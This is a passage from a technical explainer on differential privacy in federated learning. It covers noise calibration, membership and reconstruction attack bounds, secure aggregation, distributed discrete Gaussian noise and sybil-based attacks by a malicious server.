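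The sensitivity Δ is the most that one unit can change the sum. Adding or removing a client changes the sum by at most C. Replacing a client can change it by up to 2C, because the old and new gradients may point in opposite directions.

For record-level privacy, clients have to clip each record's gradient before adding the gradients together. DP-SGD, the standard algorithm for private training, does this. A single record then changes the sum by at most C, but a client with 500 records can change it by up to 500C, so the noise does little to hide the client as a whole.

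Hartmann and West point out that limiting each entry of a gradient also limits its length, but this second limit can be very loose. A gradient with a million entries between −1 and 1 can have a length of 1,000. Clipping it to length 1 instead reduces the noise needed by a factor of 1,000.

Clipping alone offers little protection because it preserves the gradient's direction. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) analysed an attack on two-layer networks in *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses* and found the same limit on its error with and without clipping.

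### How much noise

The classical rule, which Balle and Wang and Sørensen and colleagues trace to the work of Dwork and Roth, is

σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

for ε below 1. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, wrote the field's standard textbook. Hartmann and West use the same rule for their protocol.

Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, showed that the rule adds more noise than necessary and cannot simply be extended to large ε. Their analysis uses the privacy loss, the logarithm of how much more likely an output is under D than under D′. With Gaussian noise, the privacy loss is itself normally distributed, with mean Δ²/(2σ²) and variance Δ²/σ² when the two sums are Δ apart. The classical proof chooses σ so that the loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ. That is enough to satisfy the definition,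 but it is stricter than necessary, because the definition allows the outputs in question to have some probability under D′ as well. Taking this into account gives the exact condition:

Φ(Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. No formula gives σ directly, but a computer finds it quickly by trial and error. The table compares the two methods for Δ = 1 and δ = 10^−5.

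| ε | σ from the classical formula | Smallest sufficient σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 | 31 |
| 1 | 4.84 | 3.73 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

At ε = 1, the exact condition reduces the variance of the noise by about 40%. The classical rule does not cover ε = 10, and using its formula there would add too little noise, giving a true δ of about 2.3 · 10^−5.

With C = 1 and ε = 1, hiding whether a client is present therefore requires noise with σ = 3.73. Hiding whether one client has been replaced by another requires σ = 7.46 for the same ε. If σ stays at 3.73, the ε for replacement is about 2.15. None of these figures depends on the number of clients, so the noise affects the average less when the group is larger.

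### Subtracting everyone else

If the three clients have the values 7, 12 and 5 and C is 12, clipping changes nothing and the exact sum is 24. For ε = 1 and δ = 10^−5, σ must be 12 · 3.73 = 44.8. If the noise is 37, the server receives 61.

Suppose the server knows that clients 2 and 3 sent 12 and 5. It subtracts these from the noisy sum and gets 44, although client 1 actually sent 7. The server also knows that no value can exceed 12, so most of the 44 must be noise. A result of 44 is only about 1.25 times as likely if client 1 sent 12, the value that fits best, as if it sent nothing. The server therefore learns very little about client 1's value, even though it knows what every other client sent.

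With vectors the server is left with

r = g_i + noise

Knowing more about the other clients cannot help it further, because it has already removed their gradients completely.

### Membership as a statistical test

In the strongest form of membership inference, the server already has the exact gradient u that client i would have sent and tries to determine only whether the client took part. Its best method is to multiply r and u entry by entry and add the results. If u has length 1, the total is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, with mean 1 if the client took part and mean 0 if not.

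If the odds are even beforehand, the server should guess "took part" whenever the total is above ½. It is then right with probability Φ(1/(2σ)), which is 55% for σ = 3.73. The 73% figure limits how sure the server can become after seeing a particular output, except in the rare cases δ allows. As Kulynych and colleagues note, it is also the highest average accuracy that any procedure with ε = 1 could permit, because the general limit is (e^ε + δ)/(e^ε + 1). With Gaussian noise, the server's average accuracy is well below that limit because most outputs give only weak evidence.

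Some outputs do take the server past 73%. If the client took part, this happens about once in 6,200 cases, or 16 times as often as a δ of 10^−5 might suggest. δ is therefore not the probability that the limit on the evidence fails. Sørensen and colleagues give a proof that (ε, δ)-differential privacy keeps the evidence within a larger factor e^ε′, except with probability at most

δ(1 + e^(−ε′)) / (1 − e^(ε−ε′))

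For ε′ = 2, which corresponds to a rise from 50% to 88%, the upper bound on the probability is 1.8 · 10^−5. For Gaussian noise with σ = 3.73, the actual probability is around 10^−13. Failures in their simulations were also several orders of magnitude rarer than their theoretical limit.

A single accuracy figure can hide attacks in which the server names a client only when the evidence is unusually strong, but the trade-off curve f covers them. For each rate α of wrongly accusing absent clients, f(α) is the smallest share of present clients that any test can miss. At σ = 3.73, a server that wrongly accuses 1% of absent clients can correctly identify at most 2.0% of those present.

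Designers can also choose the amount of noise based on such error rates instead of ε and δ. *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* reports that this greatly reduces the noise needed for a given level of risk. It also warns against fixing only the attacker's overall advantage, because that may make attacks with few false accusations more successful.

### Further calculations on the noisy sum

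Any calculation on the noisy sum that does not use the data again has the same guarantee. This is because, if h is the calculation, h(M(D)) lies in a set S exactly when M(D) lies in the set of outputs that h maps into S, and the definition already covers that set.

Because of this property, called post-processing, the guarantee covers all the earlier attacks on a single sum. Dividing one gradient by another, peeling off examples, unmixing and gradient inversion are all calculations on that sum. The guarantee does not depend on how an attack works, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. It extends to the updated model, as long as the server learns about the data only through the noisy sum. A second sum of the same clients' data is a new release, and the privacy losses of the two add up.

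The server can also benefit from post-processing. Balle and Wang point out that it knows the noise distribution and can use it to remove some of the noise. If the entries of the true sum are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation w, the best estimate is the noisy sum multiplied by w²/(w² + σ²). With w = 1 and σ = 3.73, this reduces the mean squared error per entry from 13.9 to 0.93. Most of that gain comes from shrinking the entries towards zero, so the estimate is only slightly better than assuming every entry is zero.

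### A million dimensions

Noise with σ = 3.73 in each of a million entries has a length of about 3.73 · √1,000,000 = 3,730, while the client's gradient has a length of at most 1. An attacker who tries to read the gradient from r therefore sees almost nothing but noise and has very little information to use for gradient inversion.

The number of entries does not affect the membership test, because the test uses only the part of the noise that lies along u. That part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation 3.73, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 1/3.73 = 0.27. A designer who considered only the length of the noise could choose a much smaller σ and still see reconstruction attacks fail, but the membership test would become highly accurate.

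An attacker with a shortlist of candidates falls between these extremes. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) gives the example of a photographed car whose licence plate has four digits. The attacker only has to pick the right number out of 10,000, not reconstruct the pixels. The paper's attack computes the clipped gradient for each candidate, multiplies it with r as in the membership test, and picks the candidate with the highest total.

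An attacker does much better with a shortlist of candidate images. An attack that searched for the whole image without a shortlist began to work only at an ε between 100 and 1,000 on handwritten digits, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10 photographs. With ten candidates, the shortlist attack came close to the theoretical limit on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, 10 and 100.

### Limits on the chance of reconstruction

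Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, proved a simple limit for attackers who know every record but one. What such an attacker knows about the missing record is a probability distribution, the prior. Let κ be the chance that the best blind guess, made without seeing the output, comes close enough to count as a success. If δ = 0, the chance of success after seeing the output is at most

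κ · e^ε

To see why, suppose the attacker receives an output computed without the missing record. This output is unrelated to the record, so the attack succeeds with probability at most κ. Including the record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, which raises the bound to κ · e^ε. With a positive δ, the bound is κ · e^ε + δ.

For Gaussian noise Balle and colleagues have a better limit, which for a single sum is

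exp(−(√ln(1/κ) − C/(σ√2))²)

as long as the difference in the brackets is positive. Hayes and colleagues improved it again by working directly with the noise distribution instead of a summary of it. Kulynych and colleagues proved that success is at most 1 − f(κ) for any procedure with trade-off curve f, and for one noisy sum both results become

Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + C/σ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The table applies these limits to σ = 3.73 and C = 1, with equally likely candidates.

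| Candidates | Blind guess | κe^ε + δ | Balle and colleagues, Gaussian noise | Exact curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | no limit | 66% | 61% |
| 10 | 10% | 27% | 17% | 16% |
| 100 | 1% | 2.7% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.028% | 0.030% | 0.028% |

The 61% for two candidates is higher than the 55% for membership because two possible gradients can point in opposite directions, up to 2C apart. The limit from the exact curve could be only slightly tighter. For ten candidate gradients of length 1 at right angles to one another, the attack of Hayes and colleagues succeeds about 15% of the time, against a limit of 16%.

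At larger values of ε, membership can be easy to infer while reconstruction remains hard. At ε = 10, with σ = 0.50, the membership test is right 84% of the time, but an attacker who has to choose among 10,000 licence plates succeeds with a probability of at most 4.3%. If the attacker has already narrowed the plates down to two, that limit rises to 98%.

Balle and colleagues show that ε can be even larger for records with many features when the attacker has a very vague prior. Suppose the attacker knows only that a record with d features lies somewhere in a ball of radius 1, and counts any guess within ½ of the record as a success. Then κ is at most (½)^d. With d = 100, even ε = 50 keeps the chance of success below one in a hundred million. Real attackers know more, because photographs and medical records are far from random points in a ball.

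The choice of prior therefore matters as much as the choice of ε. Kulynych and colleagues warn that an organisation could make its system look safer by assuming an attacker who knows too little. Balle and colleagues also proved that, conversely, a procedure must satisfy differential privacy if it sufficiently limits exact reconstruction by every attacker with two candidates and suitable odds. Protection against reconstruction can require less noise than protection against membership inference only if the attacker has many candidates to choose from.

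When training takes many steps, ε and the prior together do not determine the risk. Hayes and colleagues compared training runs of 100 steps, all with ε = 4 and ten candidates. The limit on the chance of reconstruction was about 20% when each step used a random 1% of the records and about 35% when it used 99%. Kulynych and colleagues found that they needed about 20% less noise for the same risk when they set the noise using their limit instead of one based on a coarser summary.

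### Limits on the size of the error

A guess can be harmful without being exactly right, so other results limit how accurate a reconstruction can be on average. Guo, Karrer and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning*, also assume that the attacker knows all the other records. They measure privacy by a Rényi divergence, which for Gaussian noise is ε₂ = Δ²/σ². For a record with a single feature, an unbiased attack, meaning one whose guesses average out to the true value, has a mean squared error of at least

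(range of the feature)² / (4(e^ε₂ − 1))

If the feature runs from 0 to 100 and ε₂ = 2, this is 391, which corresponds to a typical error of about 20.

The formula applies only to unbiased attacks, which is a serious restriction. With σ = 3.73 and a replacement sensitivity of 2, ε₂ is 0.29 and the formula gives a typical error of at least 87. An attacker who always answers 50 is never off by more than 50, but the formula does not apply because that attacker is biased. The full theorem of Guo and colleagues also covers biased attacks, but its limit depends on how the bias varies with the data.

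Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, derived a limit for biased and unbiased attacks alike. Their attacker knows all the other records and the distribution from which every record was independently drawn. They first limit the information γ that the output contains about one record. For a single noisy sum that includes every record,

γ ≤ C² / (2σ² ln 2)

which is about 0.05 bits for σ = 3.73 and C = 1. They then combine γ with the entropy h of the data, a measure of how uncertain a record is beforehand. Apart from a small technical correction, the expected squared error over m features is at least

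(m/(2πe)) · 2^(2(h − γ)/m)

If the secret is a single normally distributed number, seeing the output reduces the attacker's typical error by at most 4%.

Bourne and Allison also calculated limits for complete training runs on four sets of images. At ε = 8, the pixel error was at least 68% to 75% of the error of the best blind guess, depending on the dataset. For celebrity photographs at ε = 16, it was at least 51%. These are population averages, so an attacker may reconstruct some people's records more accurately.

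Liu and colleagues argue that differential privacy is often stricter than protection against reconstruction requires. Their example is a model whose gradient is the sum of the records. Releasing the exact sum violates differential privacy for every ε and every δ below 1, yet an attacker without prior knowledge cannot recover any one record from it. An attacker who already knows all the other records can subtract them from the sum to get the remaining one.

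## Whether the other clients' gradients are noise enough

An attacker who can subtract everybody else's data is an extreme case. A server usually doesn't know what the other clients sent, so their gradients may hide a client much as random noise would. Adding deliberate noise would then reduce accuracy for little benefit. *Secure Aggregation Is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* (Ngo, Östman et al., 2024) describes such confidence in secure aggregation as widespread.

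The argument works well for single numbers. Hiding a value between 0 and 12 at ε = 1 took noise with a standard deviation of 44.8. Suppose that, as far as the server knows, every other client's value is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 12. The total over 144 such clients has a standard deviation of 44.9, so their values hide one more client's value about as well as the noise did. But a gradient has thousands or millions of entries.

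### How leakage falls as the group grows

Elkordy and colleagues used mutual information to measure how much the sum reveals, on average, about one client's gradient. For N clients who each use a batch of B records, they proved that one round reveals at most

k · d*/((N − 1)B) + (d*/2) · log(N/(N − 1))

Here k is a constant and d* is the number of independent directions in which gradients vary, which may be far smaller than the number of parameters.

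The second term is the exact leakage if the gradients are normally distributed. In each direction, the sum has N times the variance of one gradient, and the other clients contribute N − 1 of those N parts. The first term allows for gradients that are not normal, and it shrinks with larger batches because averages over more records are closer to normal. Both terms fall roughly as 1/N. Over T rounds, the bound is T times as large. Clients who collude with the server do not count towards N. The proof assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution and that the loss is smooth, which excludes networks with ReLUs.

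In experiments with batches of 32 and more than 20 clients, the sum revealed less than 2% of the information in a client's batch of handwritten digits (MNIST) and less than 5% for CIFAR-10 photographs. As the number of clients grew, the images reconstructed by gradient inversion got worse at almost the same rate as the leakage fell.

Another of their experiments is weak evidence that deliberate noise is pointless. With 1,000 clients, noise for a nominal ε of 10 pushed accuracy on the digits below 50%, while very little noise, nominally ε = 5,000, left it above 90%. Leakage was below 0.05% in both cases. The researchers clipped the total to length 1 instead of clipping each client's update, so their noise was large enough to hide the whole total. If each client had clipped its own update to length 1, the total could have been up to 1,000 times longer for the same noise.

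The percentages also make the leakage look smaller than it is. Elkordy and colleagues estimate that an MNIST image contains 567 bits of information, so a batch of 32 contains 18,144 bits. 2% of that is 363 bits, and a server needs only one bit to tell which of two updates a client sent.

### When the sum is private by itself

Mutual information is an average, so it can be low even if the sum completely exposes a few unusual clients. Differential privacy, by contrast, has to hold in the worst case. In *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition*, Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr (2024), three of the researchers behind the bound, study when the sum satisfies it. They consider how well single records are protected and treat the clients' data as fixed, so the only randomness comes from how each client samples its records in a round.

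They prove a guarantee for one kind of sampling, in which a client weights each of its D records by a normally distributed random number that averages 1/D, instead of picking a batch. The sum is then normally distributed too, and how well it hides a record depends on the direction in which it varies least. A covariance matrix describes this variation, and its eigenvalues are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions. If an eigenvalue is zero, the matrix is singular and the sum doesn't vary in that direction.

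Let λ be the total of the smallest eigenvalues of the clients' covariance matrices. If λ is larger than C²/D, where C is the clipping bound, one round satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with

ε = ln(1/δ)/(α − 1) + [2αBC²/D² + αC²/((α − 1)D)] / (λ − αC²/D)

for any α between 1 and λD/C². Here B sets the amount of sampling noise, which matches that of an ordinary batch of B records. More clients make λ larger and ε smaller.

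Suppose there are 100 clients with 1,000 records each, C = 1, B = 32, δ = 10^−5 and a model with 210 parameters. Each client's eigenvalues add up to at most C² = 1, so the smallest is at most 1/210. If every client's smallest eigenvalue were 1/210, the best choice of α would give ε = 0.11 for one record in one round, which is strong protection.

Most neural networks do not meet the condition. The gradients of D records vary in at most D directions, so to meet it every client would need at least as many records as the model has parameters. Zhang and colleagues extend the theorem to larger models whose gradients all lie in the same smaller space and vary in every direction within it. But checking this requires access to the individual gradients, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent.

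The special sampling also adds randomness. With ordinary batches, each client can produce only a finite number of gradients, so changing one record changes the list of possible sums, and the guarantee fails.

### A direction that only one client uses

Elkordy and colleagues had already given an example in which the other clients fail to protect part of one client's update. The last quarter of the entries is zero in the updates of clients 1, 2 and 3, but not in client 4's. The sum therefore obscures most of client 4's update but reveals its last quarter exactly, and adding a thousand more clients with the same zeros would not change this.

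Zhang and colleagues show that the sum of the clients' gradients can be differentially private without added noise only if the gradient of any record a client might hold is a weighted sum of the gradients of the records already in the data. Otherwise, some sums have zero probability unless the client holds that record, and no finite ε allows for that. δ would then have to be at least the probability that the client uses the record. For a batch of 32 from 1,200 records, that is 2.7%, thousands of times the usual 10^−5.

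Elkordy and colleagues reply that such cases are very unlikely in practice because clients who draw their data from the same distribution produce gradients in the same space. In their experiments, they rarely saw zeros line up this way. That is plausible for digits assigned at random to 50 clients. But in a keyboard model, if only one person typed a word, there is a direction in which only that person's phone contributes to the sum.

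### Telling two updates apart

Even if the other clients' updates vary in every direction, they may not vary enough. Ngo and colleagues tested this for a single round. From the point of view of client 0, the server receives

z = x_0 + y

where y is the sum of the n other clients' updates and takes the place of the noise. The question is how well y hides which of two possible updates, x or x′, client 0 sent.

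If n is large and the updates are independent, y is close to normally distributed. It varies more in some directions than in others, so the distance between x and x′ has to be measured against the variation along the line between them:

s = √((x − x′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − x′))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of y. If the noise had the same standard deviation σ in every direction, this separation would simply be the distance divided by σ. A server that wrongly rejects x with probability α must wrongly reject x′ with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − s).

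In the experiments, 100 clients held equal shares of the data, and 60, 70 or 90 of them took part in the round. Each made one pass through its data in batches of 64, training a single-layer network. The network for ADULT, a set of census records, had 210 parameters, and the one for EMNIST Digits, a set of handwritten digits, had 7,850. The attack has three steps:

1. The server simulates 25,000 client updates and uses them to estimate the mean and covariance of y.
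2. It searches 5,000 simulated updates (1,000 for the digits) for the pair with the largest separation.
3. Client 0 sends one of the two. The server subtracts each candidate from z and calculates how likely the remainder is under the estimated normal distribution p. If ln p(z − x) − ln p(z − x′) is at or below a threshold θ, it decides that the client sent x′, and otherwise x.

The last step is a likelihood-ratio test, and changing its threshold θ trades false positives for false negatives. Over 5,000 trials for each starting model, both error rates could be as low as 0.5% on ADULT, and both were lower on the digits. Deliberate noise with σ = 3.73 and C = 1 would have kept the two rates at 39% or more. Raising the number of clients from 60 to 90 made little difference.

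Ngo and colleagues also converted the error rates into lower bounds on ε and δ. With 5,000 trials, such an audit cannot show that ε is above about 7.2, even if the server never makes a mistake. The results came close to that maximum. On ADULT, a guarantee with ε = 7 would still need a δ above 0.1.

### Model size and group size

The attack succeeds because the other clients' variation is spread over too many directions. Suppose no update is longer than C. The variances of one update, added up over all d directions, then come to at most C², and those of n independent updates to at most nC². The smallest of the d variances cannot exceed their average, so in its quietest direction y has a standard deviation of at most

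C · √(n/d)

Two updates of length C that point opposite ways along this direction are 2C apart. Their separation is therefore at least

2C / (C√(n/d)) = 2√(d/n)

The table applies this to both models. The last column assumes that y is normally distributed and that the server makes both kinds of error equally often.

| Model | Clients in the round | Standard deviation in the quietest direction, for C = 1 | Separation | Each error rate |
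|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADULT, d = 210 | 60 | at most 0.53 | at least 3.8 | at most 3.0% |
| ADULT, d = 210 | 90 | at most 0.65 | at least 3.1 | at most 6.2% |
| EMNIST Digits, d = 7,850 | 60 | at most 0.09 | at least 23 | below 10^−20 |
| EMNIST Digits, d = 7,850 | 90 | at most 0.11 | at least 19 | below 10^−20 |

Deliberate noise has the full σ in every entry, but the other clients' gradients vary less in each entry as the model gets larger. Splitting the model into pieces and summing each piece separately does not help, because the privacy losses of the pieces add up.

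Hiding the replacement of one update by another at ε = 1 and δ = 10^−5 requires a separation of at most 0.27. That takes at least 56 other clients per parameter, or about 12,000 for the ADULT model and 440,000 for the digits model. A model with a million parameters would need 56 million clients in every round.

The bound of Elkordy and colleagues depends on nearly the same ratio, since its second term is about d*/(2N) when N is large. For 60 clients and 7,850 independent directions, that term is 95 bits. This is only 0.5% of the information in a batch of 32 digits, but far more than the one bit the server needs.

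The derivation allows client 0 to send any vector of length C, including two that point along the direction with the least noise. Real training may never produce such a pair, so the separations for the digits overstate what a server could achieve with real updates. On ADULT, however, the server chose its pair from simulated updates. The error rates of 0.005 there correspond to a separation of about 5.2, which is larger than the derivation requires.

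### What the server has to know

The attack would be hard to use against a real client. The server must already have two exact candidate updates and know that the client sent one of them. In the experiments, the server also chose the most distinguishable pair it could find among thousands, as differential privacy requires. A typical pair would be harder to tell apart. The test cannot reconstruct an update that is not among the candidates.

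The server also needs data from the same population as the real clients, so that it can simulate updates from similar clients. Researchers studying membership inference commonly assume that attackers have such data. Ngo and colleagues also left out the rounding that secure aggregation requires, and that rounding can improve privacy slightly.

The test favoured the clients in other ways. It used only the first round, before the server could collect more sums computed from the same data. It also treated the clients' updates as independent, but the sum would reveal more about each of them if they were related.

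### Counting natural randomness towards the noise

Even if the other clients' gradients are not noise enough, they might supply part of the noise needed. *Towards Extending Noiseless Privacy* (Grining, 2016), which predates this debate, treats an attacker's uncertainty about the rest of the data as a source of protection and combines it with a small amount of added noise.

*An Empirical Study on the Intrinsic Privacy of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2019) applies similar reasoning to the randomness of training itself. For logistic regression on four datasets, this randomness alone gave an ε of between 3.95 and 23.10, or between 1.25 and 4.22 with a tighter estimate of the sensitivity. Adding only the extra noise needed to reach a target ε gave more accurate models than existing methods with the same target. But the ε values depend on the dataset, and differential privacy has to hold for every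 dataset that clients might have.

Zhang and colleagues propose a method called water-filling. Each client calculates how much its gradient varies in every direction and adds noise only where the variance is below a target. If the target is 1 and the natural variances are 4, 0.6 and 0, the client adds variances of 0, 0.4 and 1, instead of 1 in each direction. The method gives a guarantee only when combined with their special sampling.

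In a test on MNIST with 50 clients, water-filling was much more accurate than ordinary batches with equal noise in all directions, for the same privacy. But accuracy was highest when clients used all their records in every round and added equal noise in all directions. The special sampling also adds randomness, which can outweigh the noise that water-filling saves. Finding the directions is also slow, because the work grows as the cube of the number of parameters unless clients process the gradient in pieces.

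Clipping limits the length of the summed gradients, whereas Gaussian noise has no maximum length. Zhang and colleagues warn that the randomness in the other clients' gradients may therefore do nothing to reduce the Gaussian noise needed, and they suggest trying bounded noise instead. *SoK* (2026), a survey of ways to combine cryptography with differential privacy, notes that errors from rounding and cryptographic approximations can also serve as part of the noise.

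PAC privacy instead changes the guarantee by assuming a probability distribution for the private data and limiting how much the output improves an attacker's chance of success (*Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, 2026). The amount of noise depends on how much the output varies under that distribution. *Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025) argues that this avoids a drawback of differential privacy, whose noise typically grows with √d because it has to mask worst-case changes in every entry.

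Water-filling adds the most noise in directions where gradients do not vary, while PAC privacy adds none there, because an output that never changes reveals nothing. But if the assumed distribution leaves out a rare word, PAC privacy adds no noise in that word's direction to protect someone who types it.

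## Who adds the noise, and whom the clients must trust

If the server adds the noise, it sees the exact sum first. The noise then protects the clients from people who see only the finished model, but not from the server. To protect them from the server too, someone else has to add noise before the server sees the sum.

### Three places for the noise

In central differential privacy, the clients trust the server with the exact sum, and the server adds the noise. In local differential privacy, each client adds enough noise to protect its own gradient, whatever the others do. In distributed differential privacy, each client adds a share of noise that is too small to protect it alone. Secure aggregation lets the server see only the total, which contains enough combined noise to protect each client.

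The variances of independent noise add up, which determines how much noise each arrangement produces. Suppose there are 1,000 clients with C = 1, and the sum needs noise with σ = 3.73 to give ε = 1 and δ = 10^−5. If every client adds that much, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 3.73 · √1,000 = 118. If the clients split the required noise among themselves, each adds noise with a standard deviation of only 3.73/√1,000 = 0.118.

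| Arrangement | Noise from each client | Noise in the sum | Clients rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | none | 3.73 | the server |
| Local | 3.73 | 118 | nobody else |
| Distributed, relying on all clients | 0.118 | 3.73 | secure aggregation and all 999 others |
| Distributed, relying on half the clients | 0.167 | 5.3 | secure aggregation and 500 honest clients |

Hiding which of two gradients a client sent would again take twice as much noise.

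In the last row, any 500 clients supply the full 3.73 between them, and the total rises to 5.3 if the other 500 also add their shares. This is a modest increase in noise for not having to trust half of the group. Local noise reduces precision far more, and it would take a million clients with local noise to make the average gradient as precise as it is with 1,000 clients and distributed noise.

### Hartmann and West's protocol

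Hartmann and West use the distributed arrangement in their protocol, Secret Gradient Descent. Each client masks its gradient with K random vectors. It sends these separately through Tor as short seeds, at random times so that their arrival times do not link them. To test whether a client sent a particular gradient, the server would have to find the K matching vectors among those of all the honest clients.

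This hides the individual gradients as long as two clients are honest, but it requires many seeds and a lot of computation for large models. With a million parameters and 30 bits per entry, the recommended K is 15 million. At 82 bits each, the seeds take up about 154 MB, compared with under 4 MB for the gradient. Each client would also have to generate 15 trillion random numbers per round, compared with 15 million for a model with 1,000 parameters.

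For differential privacy, Hartmann and West assume that H of the N clients are honest and have each of them add noise with variance σ²/H. The honest clients then contribute σ² in total, as required. If all N clients follow the same rule, direct addition gives

N · σ²/H = (N/H) σ²

Hartmann and West instead state a total of (1 + N − H)σ². That would be correct if each of the other N − H clients added the full σ², but a client that follows the protocol adds only σ²/H. The two formulas agree when H is 1 or N, and in between theirs is too high by

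(H − 1)(N − H)/H · σ²

For N = 1,000 and H = 500, they would predict a standard deviation of 83 instead of 5.3. Their method therefore reduces accuracy less than they claim.

The noise requires a stronger assumption about how many clients are honest than the random vectors do. To be safe with only two honest clients, every client would have to add noise of variance σ²/2. The total noise would then have a standard deviation of 83, not far below the 118 of local noise.

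### Noise in whole numbers

Secure aggregation can mask only integers modulo a fixed number m, but ordinary Gaussian noise takes fractional values. Clients could add the noise and then round, but the sum of the rounded values is not a function of the unrounded sum. For example, 0.4 + 0.4 and 0.8 + 0 are equal, but after rounding each number the totals are 0 and 1. The post-processing rule therefore does not extend the Gaussian noise's privacy guarantee from the unrounded sum to the sum the server receives.

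Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021), in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, round first and then add noise that is already a whole number. They use the discrete Gaussian distribution, which gives each integer x a probability proportional to e^(−x²/(2s²)), where s sets the spread. Each client goes through five steps:

1. Clip and scale. The client clips its gradient to length C and divides it by a step size γ. A difference of 1 in the new units is a difference of γ in the old ones.
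2. Rotate. It flips the signs of some entries in a random pattern that all clients share, then multiplies the vector by a matrix whose entries are all 1/√d or −1/√d. This keeps the length but spreads it evenly, so that (8, 0, 0, 0) becomes (4, 4, 4, 4), apart from the signs. No single entry is then likely to be too large for the range.
3. Round at random. An entry of 42.3 becomes 43 with probability 30% and 42 with probability 70%, which is correct on average. Rounding can lengthen the vector, so the client repeats this step until the length is below a set limit.
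4. Add noise. Each entry receives an independent number from the discrete Gaussian distribution.
5. Reduce modulo m. The client keeps the remainders and passes them to secure aggregation.

The server treats remainders above m/2 as negative numbers, reverses the rotation and multiplies by γ. Suppose m is 100 and three clients have the noisy entries 9, −4 and −11. They submit 9, 96 and 89, which add to 194. The server receives the remainder 94 and correctly reads it as −6. But if the true total were 53, the server would read it as −47, so m must be large enough to make such wrap-around rare.

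Earlier proposals had overlooked that a sum of discrete Gaussians is not exactly a discrete Gaussian. Kairouz and colleagues prove that it is extremely close. When two discrete Gaussians, each with variance 3, are added, the probabilities differ from those of a true discrete Gaussian by a factor of at most about 1 + 10^−12. Another earlier proposal had all clients generate the same noise from a shared secret, so any client could have removed it.

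A variant uses noise from the Skellam distribution, which describes the difference between two independent Poisson counts. The sum of independent Skellam variables also follows a Skellam distribution, so this method needs no approximation for the sum. Google analysed both kinds of noise for its own system, according to Hartmann and Kairouz.

### How many bits it takes

Each client sends d · log₂(m) bits, not counting the overhead of secure aggregation. Sending fewer bits means using a smaller m, so the steps γ must be larger to cover the same range. Rounding to coarser steps can lengthen the gradient, which raises the sensitivity and therefore the noise required. The added noise widens the range to be covered, so the steps must be larger still.

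The table uses the formulas of Kairouz and colleagues for 1,000 clients, about a million parameters (2^20) and the same level of privacy that σ = 3.73 gives without rounding. The range covers four standard deviations of the noisy sum on either side of zero.

| Bits per entry | Data sent per client | Noise needed in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2.4 MB | 3.74 |
| 16 | 2.1 MB | 3.84 |
| 14 | 1.8 MB | 10.7 |
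| 12 | 1.6 MB | no amount is enough |

With 16 bits, using integers makes a negligible difference. This agrees with the experiments of Kairouz and colleagues, in which 16 bits or fewer nearly matched the accuracy of central noise. When they trained a model to predict tags for questions on Stack Overflow, 12 bits worked only at ε = 15, the weakest guarantee they tried. Weaker guarantees need less noise, so the range can be narrower and the steps finer.

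The ε values in these training experiments apply to an observer who sees the model but doesn't know which clients took part in each round. The server usually does know, so the ε that applies to it is larger.

### Missing shares

When the clients each add a share of the noise, the sum loses the share of every client that drops out. If 100 of the 1,000 clients drop out, the noise in the sum falls from 3.73 to 3.54 and ε rises from 1 to about 1.06. If half drop out, the noise falls to 2.64 and ε rises to about 1.46. The server can replace the missing noise before it publishes the model, but this does not protect the clients from the server itself, which has already seen the sum. In Hartmann and West's protocol, a dropout leaves random vectors uncancelled and makes the sum useless, so the round has to start again. Hartmann and West recommend it only for clients with stable connections, such as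 hospitals.

Clients who deliberately add no noise have the same effect on ε as clients who drop out. So do colluding clients who tell the server what noise they added, because the server can subtract it. A designer therefore has to count only the noise from honest clients who stay to the end. If a third of the 1,000 clients may collude and another third may drop out, each client has to add noise with a standard deviation of 3.73/√333 = 0.204. When everyone takes part, the total noise has a standard deviation of 6.5, which is still far less than with local noise.

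This calculation needs an upper limit on the number of dishonest clients. A server that selects the clients and can register new ones may exceed any such limit.

### One client among fakes

*Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) describes a malicious server that fills a round with fake clients, or sybils, and selects one real client to join them. The fake clients send zeros and add no noise. Secure aggregation works correctly, but the sum it returns is the real client's gradient plus that client's small share of the noise.

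In the example with 1,000 clients, this share is 0.118. With only this much noise, a server that knows the gradient and tests whether the client sent it would be wrong about once in 90,000 cases, compared with 45% of the time under the full noise. The ε for this client rises from 1 to about 71. Adding clients to a round makes the problem worse, because each share gets smaller.

Reading an unknown gradient is still hard, because noise of 0.118 in each of a million entries has a length of 118. A malicious server can make it easier by altering the model so that a record affects only a few entries. If the whole gradient of a record with ten features falls in one neuron's weights, the noise there has a length of about 0.37, and the record is fairly easy to read. For a small colour photograph with 3,072 numbers, the noise would still be 6.5 times as long as the gradient.

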